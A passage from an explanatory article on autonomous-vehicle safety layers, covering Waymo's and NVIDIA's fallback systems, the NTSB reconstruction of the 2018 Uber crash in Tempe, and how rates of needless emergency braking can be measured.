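Neither of Waymo's articles reports how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how often it does so needlessly or how many dangerous trajectories it misses. The 2025 article claims that, over more than 100 million miles, the company's cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. That crash rate reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps, planner and choice of routes, so it doesn't show how many crashes the layer prevented. To isolate the layer's effect, Waymo would have to run the planner with and without it in simulation, as Vitelli and colleagues did, or publish an analysis of the rejected trajectories.

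### NVIDIA's parallel safety stack

In NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, a learned model does most of the driving while a conventional safety stack runs in parallel, according to the company's announcement of the software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The car has level 2 automation, so a human driver must supervise it throughout. NVIDIA also offers the design for driverless taxis.

NVIDIA uses "Halos" for its entire safety programme, from chips to inspections, but Turing Post reports that the company has also used the name for just the conventional stack beside its learned model, Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* states that "independent safety checks" accompany Alpamayo.

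An NVIDIA article on driverless taxis describes these guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that stay within defined bounds. Its examples are automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning. Of these, only emergency braking clearly replaces an action as a shield does, since a warning affects the car only if a driver or another program responds to it.

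NVIDIA describes the parallel stack as a safety-certified stack for both perception and planning, so it may detect an obstacle that the learned model has missed. SafetyNet's fallback layer lacked this potential advantage because it used the same perception output as the planner. The benefit of a second perception system depends on how often both systems fail in the same situation, such as heavy rain, and NVIDIA gives no figures for this.

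A car with two complete stacks needs a way to choose which one drives. At the CES technology show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low, according to TechInformed (2026). Switching on low confidence is different from checking whether an action is safe, because a model can be confident and wrong. Similarly, the network in Borquez and Fisac's racing shield could rate a slippery bend as familiar. Huang's description does not rule out a separate check on each trajectory, but NVIDIA has not published the evaluator's rule.

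These documents also do not include figures on how often the conventional stack takes over, brakes needlessly or fails to act. Carmakers and regulators may have them, but outsiders can assess only the design.

### What false alarms did to emergency braking in Tempe

A crash in 2018 shows why the rate of false alarms matters for safety as well as comfort. On the evening of March 18, a Volvo test SUV belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, supervised by an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed it second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

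Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took control. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

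After the delay, the system braked up to its limits only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the system never predicts that she will enter the SUV's lane |
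| 1.5 s | The system finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | It predicts a bicycle directly in the SUV's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph (17.4 m/s) |

The system lost most of the available time before the emergency procedure began. It discarded an object's previous positions whenever the classification changed, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

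By the time it recognised the emergency, the SUV was travelling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph), and its recorded speeds put it about 22 m from the point of impact. At 7 m/s², it would have needed

19.3²/(2 × 7) = 26.6 m

to stop. The limit on jerk was even more restrictive. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s², which was longer than the time remaining. If the system had started to brake at once within both limits, the SUV would still have reached the pedestrian at about 35 mph. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. The limits that kept false alarms from causing violent braking therefore also removed most of the benefit of braking in a real emergency.

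The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to make errors. It criticizes Uber for combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften an impact, and for not compensating with other safeguards. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators contributed. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond.

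People are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. In road tests that rely on an operator to correct a learned planner's mistakes, a better planner can therefore make the operator less reliable.

The SUV also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands if both systems tried to use them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system active. The simulated SUV avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

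After the crash, Uber left Volvo's braking on, shortened the suppression period in stages before removing it, and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with software that predicted pedestrians' paths better. The result therefore does not show how many false alarms the old system would have produced at 45 mph without the suppression period.

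### Measuring false alarms

False alarms are difficult to measure because a good system should have very few. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, explains how a developer could measure them. One of its example safety requirements is at most one needless emergency braking per 10,000 hours at high speed, for a car with a supervising driver. This figure is not a measured result for any NVIDIA product.

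If a system brakes needlessly once per 10,000 hours on average, its chance of completing 30,000 hours without needless braking is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 hours without needless braking to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours. The hours must also reflect how customers drive, because data collected mostly on motorways provides little evidence about city junctions.

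Developers can replay recorded sensor data instead of driving these hours again for each version of the software. Topan and colleagues do this and count every time the new version would have braked. The recording cannot show how traffic would have reacted, but a needless brake command counts as a failure regardless. The automatic analysis is designed to flag too many events, which people then review.

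Replay is less suitable for testing whether an intervention prevents a crash, because that depends on how the car and the other vehicles move afterwards. Topan and colleagues simulate turns across traffic at junctions, with other road users that can react. They compare simulated drives with real ones to measure how realistic the simulator is.

The San Francisco test covered 150 miles, which takes ten hours at 15 mph and is far too short for this kind of evidence. A developer would also have to publish the rate of missed hazards alongside the rate of false alarms, because a system can avoid needless braking by braking less often.
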